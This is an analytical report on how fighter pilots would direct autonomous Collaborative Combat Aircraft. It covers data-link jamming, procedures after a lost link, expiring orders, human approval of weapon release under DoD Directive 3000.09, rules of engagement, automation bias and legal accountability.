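Link 16, the standard data network for American and allied combat aircraft, resists jamming by frequency hopping, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Communication Systems* describes as rapid switching between frequencies in a sequence available to authorised radios. Link 16 hops among 51 frequencies, and an enemy who doesn't know the sequence has to spread the jamming across most of them. *NCW 101* points out that hopping makes jamming harder but doesn't prevent it. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that General Atomics and BAE Systems have used Link 16 to control electronic warfare equipment on an MQ-20, much as the F-22 pilot would control the two jammers.

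Link 16 can also reveal a stealth fighter's position. The fighter's shape reduces the radar energy it reflects but does not hide its own transmissions. An ordinary Link 16 antenna transmits in all directions, and two enemy receivers far apart can locate the source by crossing their bearings. More power would help the pilot's orders get through, but four times the power also doubles the distance at which the enemy can detect them.

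The F-35's Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL) avoids much of this by sending a narrow beam straight to the receiving aircraft. Shephard Media's *MADL becomes a universal translator* explains that MADL's high frequencies, between 12 and 18 gigahertz, let small antennas form such beams. A directional antenna can also help against jamming. If the carrier's antenna were only a hundredth as sensitive toward the enemy as toward the F-22, the jamming in the example would fall from 870 times the signal to less than nine times.

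However, a narrow beam has to point at the right place. A beam five degrees wide is about five kilometres across at the carrier's distance. If the carrier turns across the beam at 250 metres a second just as contact breaks, the carrier leaves the beam in about ten seconds, and the two aircraft have to search for each other.

The data link that F-22s use with each other doesn't work directly with MADL. In a test called Project Hydra, an F-22 exchanged data with five F-35s through translation equipment aboard a U-2 spy plane, according to Janes. A formation that depends on a single translating aircraft loses the connection if the enemy shoots that aircraft down or forces it to retreat.

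The BANSHEE link suits groups of uncrewed aircraft better. Up to 32 radios can form a mesh, in which each passes on messages for the others, so the F-22 and its eight CCAs would fit easily. A jamming aircraft between the F-22 and a missile carrier could relay an order that wouldn't arrive directly, provided its own jamming left that frequency clear. But the small radio supports antennas that transmit in all directions, and L3Harris designed it for cruise missiles and other aircraft that a commander can accept losing. The standard version works only when two aircraft approach or separate at 250 knots or less. If an F-22 and a CCA each fly at 250 metres a second in opposite directions, they separate at about 970 knots. L3Harris' *Modular Payload Compliant BANSHEE Transceiver* (2025) lists a 1,000-knot option, which would just cover that case.

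An aircraft with several links can switch to another when one fails. ASDNews' *BBN Technologies unveils autoswitching system that keeps critical data alive* (2026) describes a system, developed with Air Force Research Laboratory funding, that automatically picks the best surviving link, from satellites to low-power tactical radios. Automatic switching would save the pilot time, but the cockpit display should show when the formation has dropped to a slow link, because a play that relies on shared radar data may no longer work.

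### How much a nearby pilot helps

Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel argued for keeping a crewed aircraft close to the CCAs to reduce the risk of losing contact. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told a Defense One event in January 2025 that the Air Force expected a CCA to lose contact less often if a person was flying close beside it.

The physics supports him, since with the same radio, an F-22 at 59 kilometres delivers a signal 46 times as strong as an operator at 400 kilometres. But the distant operator can use a ground station or a large aircraft with a bigger antenna and a stronger transmitter, or connect by satellite, as in the F-35 test announced in May 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the low-orbit satellite connection was meant to resist enemy jamming better, but doesn't describe any jamming during the test.

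A single pilot also can't stay close to all eight aircraft when they are defending in two directions. If the F-22 joins the carriers on one side, the carriers on the other side, 113 kilometres away, lose contact while the jammer is still more than 200 kilometres from them. Moving closer to the CCAs also brings the pilot closer to the enemy.

Kunkel is probably right about CCAs that stay near the fighter. His argument is weaker for those sent far ahead, which are the most likely to lose contact, and he published no measurements. A nearby pilot should make lost links less frequent, but every CCA still needs instructions for losing contact. The CSIS study of who should control CCAs doesn't set out what a CCA should do when the link fails. It calls for fast, high-capacity links between pilots and CCAs, and it assumes in its fictional war that both sides can still support their forces from space.

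### False positions

An enemy can also interfere with satellite navigation by jamming the signals or sending false ones. A CCA can detect that it has lost the signals, but it may accept false ones and fly to the wrong place. If it has also lost its link, nobody can correct it.

False navigation data undermines every safeguard that depends on position. Drawbridge forbids CCAs to go more than 100 kilometres from the radar plane, but an aircraft with false data would apply that limit in the wrong place. It might also stray off its reserved route home and into another formation.

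The best protection is to compare the satellite position with a second source, such as an inertial navigation system, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements and needs no outside signal. A typical one drifts by about one nautical mile an hour, or roughly 300 metres in ten minutes. If false signals move the apparent position by ten metres every second, the two sources will differ by about six kilometres after ten minutes, far more than normal drift. The CCA should then stop using satellite navigation and tell the pilot if it can.

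L3Harris says the newer BANSHEE radio also supports navigation relative to other aircraft. Aircraft in the mesh could use this to keep their spacing without satellites, but they would lose it too if jamming broke the mesh.

### Five things a silent aircraft can do

Makers and operators have long programmed uncrewed aircraft to respond to a lost link, but the responses differ. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that these differences make the aircraft less predictable for air traffic controllers. A fighter pilot would have the same difficulty if an FQ-42 turned for home after losing contact while an FQ-44 kept circling.

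| Choice | Where it helps | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | Fuel is low or the aircraft has nothing left to do | The enemy can clear the sky of CCAs just by jamming |
| Hold in a set area | Jamming may soon stop | A circling aircraft is an easy target |
| Continue the task | The task still makes sense without new information | The pilot may have changed the plan |
| Rejoin the F-22 | A shorter distance may restore the link | A silent jet flies towards the fighter and may lead the enemy to it |
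| Follow another CCA | The other aircraft still has contact | Both may go the wrong way |

Returning to base is the safest default in peacetime, when an uncontrolled aircraft is mainly a danger to others. In combat, that default would let the enemy send all eight CCAs home with a few minutes of jamming, without firing a missile. Continuing the task keeps them useful, but only while their last orders still fit the situation. A CCA that rejoins should fly to an agreed point behind the F-22, at a reserved altitude, so that it never has to approach the fighter without communications.

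### Orders that expire

An expiring order includes a time after which the CCA must stop relying on it. The right time depends on how quickly the situation changes. Suppose Drawbridge makes sense while the enemy fighters are within 30 kilometres of where the pilot expected them. At 300 metres a second, they could be beyond that distance after 100 seconds.

The carriers need about four minutes to reach their blocking positions, so a 100-second order would expire on the way. A five-minute order would cover the trip, but by then the enemy could be 90 kilometres from the expected position. A better order would last five minutes but end sooner if the carrier's own sensors showed that the enemy group had turned away.

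The pilot can renew an order for the whole formation with one short message. Orders lasting 100 seconds need 36 renewals an hour, and orders lasting five minutes need 12. Each renewal gives the enemy another chance to locate the F-22, which is a good reason not to make orders shorter than necessary. The fighter's computer could send renewals automatically, but it should stop if the pilot doesn't occasionally confirm that they still want the play.

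Only instructions to do something should expire. A ban on crossing a border or entering another formation's altitude block has to remain in force, because losing contact does not authorize the CCA to do either. It should use its own clock to determine when orders expire, since false satellite signals can give the wrong time as well as the wrong position.

The table below is a proposal, and its times are invented. A CCA that has tried every controller on its list without reaching one would use the first row that fits. Nothing in the table permits it to fire while out of contact, which is a separate decision.

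| Fuel | Mission phase | Weapons | Time since last order | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only enough to get home | Any | Any | Any | Go home by the reserved route |
| Enough to stay | Flight to the patrol area | Any | Any | Continue to the patrol area and hold there for up to ten minutes, then go home |
| Enough to stay | Patrol | Any | Under ten minutes | Continue the patrol |
| Enough to stay | Patrol | Any | Ten minutes or more | Fly to the rejoin point |
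| Enough to stay | Fight | Missile carrier with none left | Any | Go home by the reserved route |
| Enough to stay | Fight | Missiles left, or an aircraft that carries none | Under five minutes | Continue the play |
| Enough to stay | Fight | Missiles left, or an aircraft that carries none | Five minutes or more | Follow a CCA that still has contact. If there is none, fly to the rejoin point |
| Enough to stay | Flight home | Any | Any | Continue home |

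A missile carrier that has fired all its missiles goes home, because only the pilot should decide to use it as a decoy. A jammer should stop transmitting when its order expires, because friendly aircraft may need the frequency. An aircraft that reaches the rejoin point should wait ten minutes for contact and then go home. If contact returns at any stage, the aircraft should report its position and fuel and wait for a new order before going back to the fight.

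A CCA that loses contact has to take the mission phase from the last order it received. In the invented mission, the silent missile carrier lost contact before the pilot ordered Drawbridge, so it still follows its patrol instructions. It stays on the centre line for up to ten minutes while the other three carriers move out to the sides. That may waste its missiles, but the pilot knows where it is and can keep the other aircraft out of its way.

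### Trials without communications

DARPA ran the best-documented American trials of aircraft working through a communications failure more than seven years ago, under a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). Before CODE, according to DARPA (2019), an uncrewed aircraft that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission. CODE was meant to let a team of aircraft share information and change its plan without human input.

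DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a 2018 test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, where up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones flew together against simulated air defences. At first, a human commander gave them objectives and supervised them. The testers then cut communications and satellite navigation for long periods, and the aircraft kept to the purpose of the plan and dealt with both expected and unexpected targets. They still exchanged small amounts of data with one another, so the test did not show what they would do if each lost all contact.

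The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six RQ-23 Tigersharks and up to 14 simulated aircraft in four runs. The software used plays, which its developers could change between missions. DARPA reported success with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable, but did not say how many tasks failed or how many decisions were wrong.

CODE shows that a team can do useful work after losing its human controller. It is weaker evidence about how CCAs would perform, because the Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the intended aircraft. During a two-second delay in sharing information, an aircraft travels 50 metres at 25 metres a second and 500 metres at 250 metres a second. The testers scaled the simulated threats to the slower aircraft, which made the trial fair but did not show whether the software could react quickly enough in a fight between jets.

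CODE passed to the Navy, whose later work has used faster aircraft. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) reports a second successful demonstration of coordination between autonomous aircraft, held in December 2025 with jet-powered BQM-177A target drones. The CCA formation flight that Stassis reported in November 2026 was another step. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, an account of the April 2026 exercise at Edwards, mentions a "contested environment" but not jamming or lost links. None of these is a public repeat of CODE's test with real CCAs.

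In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe software from their company, MSBAI, for directing teams of up to 200 simulated aircraft. The simulator can delay or lose messages and block radio and satellite navigation in chosen areas. Fixed rules reject any tactic that needs more working aircraft or better communications than the team has, and impose a fallback when no permitted tactic remains. A CCA play needs similar rules for when part of the formation goes silent.

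The results are a reason for caution. In one comparison, further training raised the share of successful simulated missions from 56% to 70%, but the share with a collision rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Grosvenor and colleagues treated separation between aircraft as something to weigh against other goals rather than as a fixed limit. They modeled jammers as simple fixed zones, which they acknowledge don't reproduce real radio conditions. They don't report how much jamming alone changed the results.

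### The Russian drone over Ukraine

The only widely reported combat case that may involve a lost link occurred on 5 October 2024, when a fighter shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine. The S-70 is an uncrewed stealth aircraft about as large as a fighter, and Russia had developed it to work with its crewed Su-57.

The loss of the aircraft is well established. *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (The Aviationist, 2024) describes videos of the attack and photographs that identified the wreckage. *Prototype Russian S-70 Stealthy Drone Crashes In Eastern Ukraine* (Overt Defense, 2024) reports that one part carried markings for the fourth prototype. The wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory and included part of a glide bomb. Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, took the bomb as a sign that the aircraft was on a combat mission, although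 unnamed Russian officials had described a test flight.

The attacker was probably a Russian Su-57. Jennings could not confirm the aircraft type from the video, and DefenseMirror's *Russian S-70 “Okhotnik” Heavy Stealth Drone Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2024) reported an early claim that a Ukrainian Su-27 had fired the missile. But Overt Defense's description of the footage suggests that a Russian aircraft followed the drone out of Russian-held territory.

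The cause is much less certain. Russian bloggers and unnamed officials said that the S-70 had malfunctioned or stopped responding. Kyiv Post, citing radio intercepts, reports that the Su-57 pilot tried and failed to regain control. Analysts told the BBC that Ukrainian jamming was a possible reason (*Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*), but neither government had commented officially. A broken radio or faulty flight controls would fit the public evidence equally well.

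It's also unclear whether the two aircraft were working as a team. The Kyiv aviation expert Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi suggested that the Su-57 might have been relaying signals from a ground station. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine*, a former senior US Air Force official thought it more likely that Russia had sent the fighter after a drone already out of control. If the S-70 lost its link while the Su-57 was escorting it, the incident is evidence against relying on a nearby pilot. If the fighter arrived afterwards, the incident shows only that getting close didn't restore control.

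In both accounts, the aircraft kept flying towards enemy territory. A rule to turn back at a set boundary might have saved it if its navigation and flight controls still worked. CCAs need such a boundary, and commanders need to decide before take-off who may order the destruction of one that crosses it and who would carry out the order. Russia apparently risked one of about 30 Su-57s to stop its drone. In the invented mission, the only fighter available to chase a stray CCA is the F-22 protecting the radar plane.

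## Who decides to fire

The Air Force has promised that a person will decide every time a CCA releases a weapon. It hasn't said publicly whether the pilot must approve each missile, each target or a whole group of enemy aircraft. Pentagon policy allows all three, and with senior officials' approval it also allows an aircraft to choose its own targets.

### The steps of a missile shot

An attack on a distant aircraft takes several steps, and software could carry out most of them. The table lists the steps in one shot by a missile carrier during Drawbridge, the invented play for protecting the radar plane.

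| Step | What happens | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor aircraft finds something flying towards the radar plane | Software |
| Identify | The formation works out whether it is hostile, friendly or civilian | Software in clear cases, the pilot in doubtful ones |
| Assign | One carrier gets the target | Software suggests, and the pilot can change it |
| Authorise | A person permits the attack | The pilot or another authorised person |
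| Launch | The carrier moves into range and fires | Software |
| Support the missile | The carrier sends the missile new target positions until the missile's own radar takes over | Software |
| Assess | The formation checks whether the missile hit | Software, but the pilot decides whether to attack again |

DARPA has proposed a similar division, in which a person would choose the targets and weapons while the aircraft would handle manoeuvres and the details of the engagement (quoted in Moscioni, 2025, *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*).

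Authorisation, the step that officials talk about, is only as reliable as the identification before it. If the display marks an airliner as a bomber, a pilot who approves the attack does so on false information.

### Missile, target, group or zone

Suppose three enemy fighters approach from each side, and the commander wants two missiles fired at each fighter. An approval takes five seconds of the pilot's full attention. As the fighters approach, the pilot can spare only a quarter of their attention for the CCAs, so each approval takes 20 seconds. The carriers have to fire 70 seconds before the enemy reaches Drawbridge's 150-kilometre line.

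| What the pilot approves | Number of approvals | Total time | Enemy's distance from the radar plane when the pilot must start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each missile | 12 | 240 seconds | 243 km |
| Each target | 6 | 120 seconds | 207 km |
| Each group | 2 | 40 seconds | 183 km |
| A zone | 1 | 20 seconds | The pilot can approve it before the enemy appears |

A pilot who starts earlier has to decide while the sensor data on the enemy is still poor. Approving each missile takes a lot of time and adds little safety, because firing a second missile at the same fighter doesn't make the fighter's identity any less certain. Approving each target makes sense when the aircraft might differ, for example if one could be a friendly jet returning home.

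Group approval saves the most time during the fight, provided the pilot approves a list of specific aircraft. If the list names three aircraft and a fourth joins them, the carriers shouldn't fire at the fourth without a new approval.

With a zone, the pilot permits attacks on any aircraft that fits a description, within a set area and time. The software then picks the targets. This takes almost none of the pilot's attention, but nobody checks an aircraft that strays into the zone.

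### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which classifies weapon systems by who selects the target. It keeps the 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes, of an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after a person has switched it on. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains. An operator-supervised system counts as autonomous because it selects its own targets, even though a person watches and can stop it.

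The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous therefore falls between the last two rows of the table above. A CCA is semi-autonomous if its pilot approves missiles, targets or listed groups, and autonomous if the pilot approves a zone, even if the pilot watches the aircraft throughout.

Designers must build both kinds to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no fixed level and doesn't require a person to approve each attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a defence official's statement that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the directive, but the directive's standard is looser than that.

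The Department of Defense also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The operator's display must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. The services must also develop doctrine, TTPs and training for these weapons, so the Air Force must write doctrine for armed CCAs.

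Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before the weapon enters service. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can require both approvals again. If a CCA chose its own targets, this would seriously hinder updating its software overnight.

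The directive has several exemptions, and they would divide the invented formation as follows.

| Aircraft and use | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Unarmed sensor aircraft | Outside the directive |
| Jammers acting against enemy equipment | No senior review, because the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Missile carriers attacking targets the pilot selected | No senior review, because they are semi-autonomous |
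| Missile carriers choosing which incoming missiles to shoot down, with the pilot supervising | No senior review, because they are defending a crewed aircraft from an urgent attack |
| Missile carriers choosing enemy fighters in a zone | Senior review |

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval only if they have no mode designed to work autonomously. If engineers added a zone mode to the carriers' software, the Air Force would need that approval even if pilots seldom used the mode.

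Whether CCAs have gone through a senior review isn't public. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. By August 2023 an official had said that the process had begun but that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon can waive the review for an urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws).

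The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but by early December no new version had appeared in public, so the January 2023 text is still the latest available. A week after the order, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. His questions included how it would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

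### The missile firings of 2026

Both types of CCA fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile in 2026, the YFQ-44A in July and the YFQ-42A in November. Each time, the target was digital, meaning it existed only as data.

Anduril has given the fuller account of who made the decision. Its vice president Mark Shushnar said that the YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base and that the company's software received a target's position and movement. An operator then told the aircraft to attack, and it fired "as instructed" (Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026)). Neither the company nor the Air Force has named the operator or said where that person was. The operator can't have been an F-22 pilot in flight, because an F-22 did not direct a CCA until October, and seems most likely to have been at a ground station.

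The U.S. Air Force stated after the July test that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon belongs "exclusively" to a human operator. In the same release, Gen. Dale White said such tests show that a CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if a person approves the target and the aircraft handles the launch. But "parameters" could also mean an area, a time and a type of target, and the pilot would then be approving a zone rather than a specific target. The Air Force should clarify which meaning it intends.

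The reports also disagree about whether the missile was inert, though this does not affect who authorised the shot. An Air Force spokesperson said it was (Air Force Times, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026), but D'Urso saw yellow and brown bands on it, which mark an explosive warhead and fuel (*YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, 2026).

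*YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A launched a missile from an internal weapons bay over the China Lake range in California in November. Nobody has disclosed who authorised the shot. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes an Air Force statement that earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out "operator commands" precisely. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), a company spokesperson declined to discuss lessons from the test, and the Air Force plans to release only "limited details" of the Emerald Flag exercise that follows it.

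The July test is good evidence that a CCA can wait for a person's order and then fire correctly. It used one planned, simulated target, so it didn't test whether a pilot can approve six targets in two minutes or whether an operator can tell an enemy from an airliner. Australia's MQ-28 test came closer to combat, with the crew of a radar plane authorising a shot at a real target drone, but it also had only one planned target.

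### What rules of engagement would have to add

Rules of engagement for a war are usually secret, but their general form is well known. Air defence units use three settings that would suit CCAs. Under "weapons hold", units fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything not identified as friendly. If the pilot must approve every target, the CCAs are always on weapons hold, whatever setting applies to the F-22.

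The identification rules would have to state what evidence is enough to classify an aircraft as hostile, how recent it must be and how many independent sensors must agree. Independence matters because CCAs share data. If one sensor aircraft mistakes an airliner for a bomber and sends that identification to three carriers, the pilot's display could show four aircraft in agreement when there is only one piece of evidence. A missing reply to an electronic friend-or-foe signal isn't enough, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may have failed.

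An approval should also expire, because another aircraft could fly close enough to the target for a carrier to confuse the two. An airliner 33 kilometres from an enemy fighter, closing at 550 metres a second, reaches it in one minute. If approvals last one minute and the pilot needs two minutes to approve six targets, the first approvals expire before the pilot finishes. The carriers would have to fire as each approval arrived, or the pilot would have to approve targets in listed groups.

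**Self-defence.** Crews may defend themselves, but a CCA that shoots down a crewed fighter to protect itself kills a person to save a machine. The Department of Defense exempts a supervised system from senior review when it defends an uncrewed vehicle against "materiel targets", meaning equipment. An incoming missile clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear that a fighter with a pilot inside does.

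A sensible rule would let a CCA turn away, jam and release decoys without asking, and shoot down an incoming missile if the pilot is supervising. The CCA shouldn't fire at a crewed aircraft just to save itself. The drawback is that an enemy who learned of this rule could attack isolated CCAs at little risk. But the commander has already decided how many CCA losses are acceptable. An enemy who fires at a CCA has also shown hostile intent, so the pilot can approve a shot quickly while the link works.

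The lost-link table for the invented mission permits no firing. Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an attack as intended must stop or get further input from its operator, and a CCA can't get that input without a link. The silent missile carrier lost contact before the pilot had approved any target, so it should hold fire.

The answer is less obvious for a carrier that loses contact ten seconds after the pilot approves a target. The pilot's choice is probably still good, so the carrier could reasonably fire if the approval has not expired and its own sensors have followed the same aircraft without a break. But the pilot might have changed their mind and been unable to say so, which is another reason for approvals to expire quickly.

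Zone permission without a link would go much further, because the software would choose targets and nobody could stop it. The exemptions for defence would no longer apply, since they require a supervisor. Commanders may still want this option, because without it an enemy can stop the carriers from firing by jamming them. An air force that wants it should openly seek senior approval, with narrow limits on place and time, rather than add it in a software update.

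Cancelling an attack is easy before launch. After launch, the abort command has to travel over the pilot's link to the carrier and the carrier's link to the missile. In the invented mission, the missile flies for about 70 seconds. If its own radar takes over for the last 15, the pilot has about 55 seconds to notice a mistake and get the carrier to steer the missile away. The rules should specify how late an abort can work, because a pilot who overestimates that time may fire too readily.

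Only the person with custody of a carrier should be able to authorise its shots, but any authorised controller should be able to order it to hold fire. An enemy with a stolen key could then stop the carriers from firing, but would need custody of them to make them fire.

### How much approval is enough

The Air Force's public position is that a person must decide on each weapon release. In an earlier announcement, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*, a person keeps this authority "throughout development and testing", which leaves wartime open, but the July statement has no such limit.

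People who want approval for each attack argue that a person can notice things nobody wrote into the software. A pilot may know that a friendly flight is late, or that an aircraft flying oddly is in trouble rather than attacking. International support for human control is broad but vague. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons in September 2025, while NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase makes clear whether one approval can cover three aircraft.

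Others think it is enough for a person to approve a bounded task. Pilots already leave part of the attack to a machine when they fire an AIM-120, because the missile's own radar finds the target at the end of its flight. A commander who sets careful limits on the ground, with legal advice and time to think, can also exercise more judgment than a pilot hurriedly tapping a screen. A Senate committee seems to accept both ideas. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the committee's 2027 defence bill endorses autonomous weapons while stressing human judgment and ultimate human responsibility.

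The weakness of approving a task is that the facts can change between the approval and the shot. This matters little over empty ocean that airliners have left, but a great deal near a busy air route or a formation of 150 friendly aircraft.

A more sceptical view is that human approval becomes a formality at combat speed, whatever the rules require. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. On this view, a pilot who approves the only target on the screen merely confirms a decision the software has already made. Just Security favours tightening the current definitions rather than replacing them, but doubts that they can handle different kinds of target groups.

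The sceptics' argument is stronger at short range. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, described by Moscioni, an AI program decisively beat a skilled fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight. In a dogfight, a pilot has no time to approve each shot by another aircraft. In the invented mission, the enemy is still more than 180 kilometres from the radar plane when the pilot must decide, which leaves time for a real choice about two groups and perhaps about six targets. The Air Force could keep its promise in long-range combat. For dogfights, it would have to either keep CCAs out or admit that a person approves only the decision to join.

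### When people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) list it among the common objections to military decision-support software, along with action bias, the urge to act when waiting would be wiser. They also warn that an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another, and cite a defence of deferring to such software under certain conditions.

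In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile built to attack radars. Its operators believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide. A person authorised the shot, but nobody corrected the misclassification in time.

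People also go wrong by ignoring correct data. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers recorded that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The passengers might have survived if the crew had paid closer attention to the data.

Neither case shows how often such errors happen, and both involved equipment much older than a CCA's. The complacency the Munich researchers saw in their simulator is closer to the present problem. But their pilots were supervising tasks in general, so the results don't show how carefully a pilot would check a target before firing.

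The value of a pilot's approval depends on how many of the software's mistakes the pilot catches. Suppose the software wrongly labels a friendly aircraft as hostile once in every 50 targets, and errors are independent. With six targets, the chance of at least one error is about 11%. A hurried pilot who catches 30% of the errors reduces the chance of approving an attack on a friendly aircraft to about 8%, while a pilot who catches 90% reduces it to about 1%. These figures are invented, but an air force could measure the real ones by putting false targets into simulated missions and recording how many the pilots reject.

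Such tests would also show whether a different display helps. For example, the display could show the pilot the evidence for an identification before the software's conclusion, or make the pilot choose between two possible targets. Either would take longer than pressing a button. If pilots still catch few errors, more approvals will not make the formation much safer, and the effort should go into better identification.

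### Who answers for a mistake

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and to take feasible precautions. These duties fall on people and states. The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The defence official quoted by NOTUS said responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

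The legal test for the pilot is what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time. A pilot who approves an attack after two independent sensors identify an enemy bomber has probably committed no crime, even if the aircraft turns out to be an airliner, because war crimes generally require intent or, in some courts, recklessness. A pilot who never looked at the evidence could still face military discipline. Discipline is the usual response when the aircraft attacked is a friendly fighter, because the law of armed conflict mainly protects civilians and people in enemy hands.

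A **commander** is responsible for their own orders. Command responsibility also covers a commander who knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine fits CCAs poorly because software can't commit a crime. A court would more likely examine the commander's own choices, such as approving a zone across an airliner route or flying a new software version after testers reported that it misidentified aircraft.

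The developer is the hardest to hold responsible. An engineer who wrote faulty code years before a war rarely has the knowledge or intent that a criminal charge requires. In American civil courts, a defence contractor can often escape liability if it built what the government specified and warned of dangers it knew about.

Software could therefore kill civilians without any individual being guilty. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces do and owes compensation if they break the law, but that punishes nobody and gives engineers little reason to be careful. If the official position puts responsibility on the operator, a pilot who had five seconds and a misleading screen could also be unfairly blamed for a fault that a tester had months to find.

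Doctrine can reduce both problems by naming who approves what. A commander would approve the identification standard and any zone, a testing authority would approve each software version, and the pilot would approve the targets. The Department of Defense already calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit. Each CCA should therefore record who had custody, what the pilot's screen showed when the pilot approved the target, and which sensors supplied the evidence. Without the screen record, investigators could establish that the pilot approved the target but not whether the pilot had reason to refuse.

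## What other air forces have written and tried

No major air force outside the United States has published a doctrine for a fighter pilot directing several autonomous aircraft. Britain has published the most about how such aircraft would fit into its forces, and Australia has the best-documented flights. China has built a two-seat stealth fighter partly for this job, but most public evidence about it comes from state media. In most foreign flights on record, the person directing the drone did not also have to fly a fighter.

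### Britain

British officials call these aircraft autonomous collaborative platforms, or ACPs, a term that covers aircraft from throwaway drones to jets like the American CCAs. The Royal Air Force's March 2024 *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* set a goal of flying them routinely with crewed aircraft by 2030.

The strategy sorts ACPs into three tiers. Tier 1 aircraft are disposable and fly one mission or very few. Tier 2 aircraft should survive their missions, but commanders accept that some won't. Losing a Tier 3 aircraft would significantly affect how the RAF fights. These tiers are the nearest thing any air force has published to a rule on acceptable losses, and they would give a pilot a quick way to judge which aircraft to risk.

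Its weakness is that an aircraft's tier depends on its type, regardless of how few remain. All eight CCAs in the invented mission would probably start in Tier 2. Once the enemy had shot down one of the two sensor aircraft, the pilot would need to protect the other as if it were in Tier 3. A doctrine based on the tiers would have to let commanders move aircraft between tiers during a campaign.

The strategy includes protecting radar planes and similar aircraft among the jobs for ACPs, but it doesn't settle who would direct the ACPs. In a footnote, the RAF predicts that "remote mission operators" will direct growing numbers of aircraft as autonomy improves, but it gives no figure and doesn't say whether they would sit in a cockpit or on the ground. The RAF also listed a new "planning and operating model" among the things it had yet to develop, and promised to resolve open questions about tactics,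 ethics and law. In 2024 it therefore regarded most of what a doctrine would contain as work still to do.

The RAF warns that the certification level of its autonomous collaborative platforms may mean that crews do all their training in simulators. A pilot's first time directing real aircraft could then be in a war. Simulators are good for rehearsing plays but can miss effects such as wind.

The strategy's glossary adopts NATO's useful distinction between an automated system, which follows set rules to a predictable result, and an autonomous one, which pursues a goal by a "potentially unpredictable course of action". A play needs both. In Drawbridge, for example, the limits on altitude and distance should be automated, while the carriers can choose their own paths within them. Doctrine could require every play to state which parts the pilot can count on.

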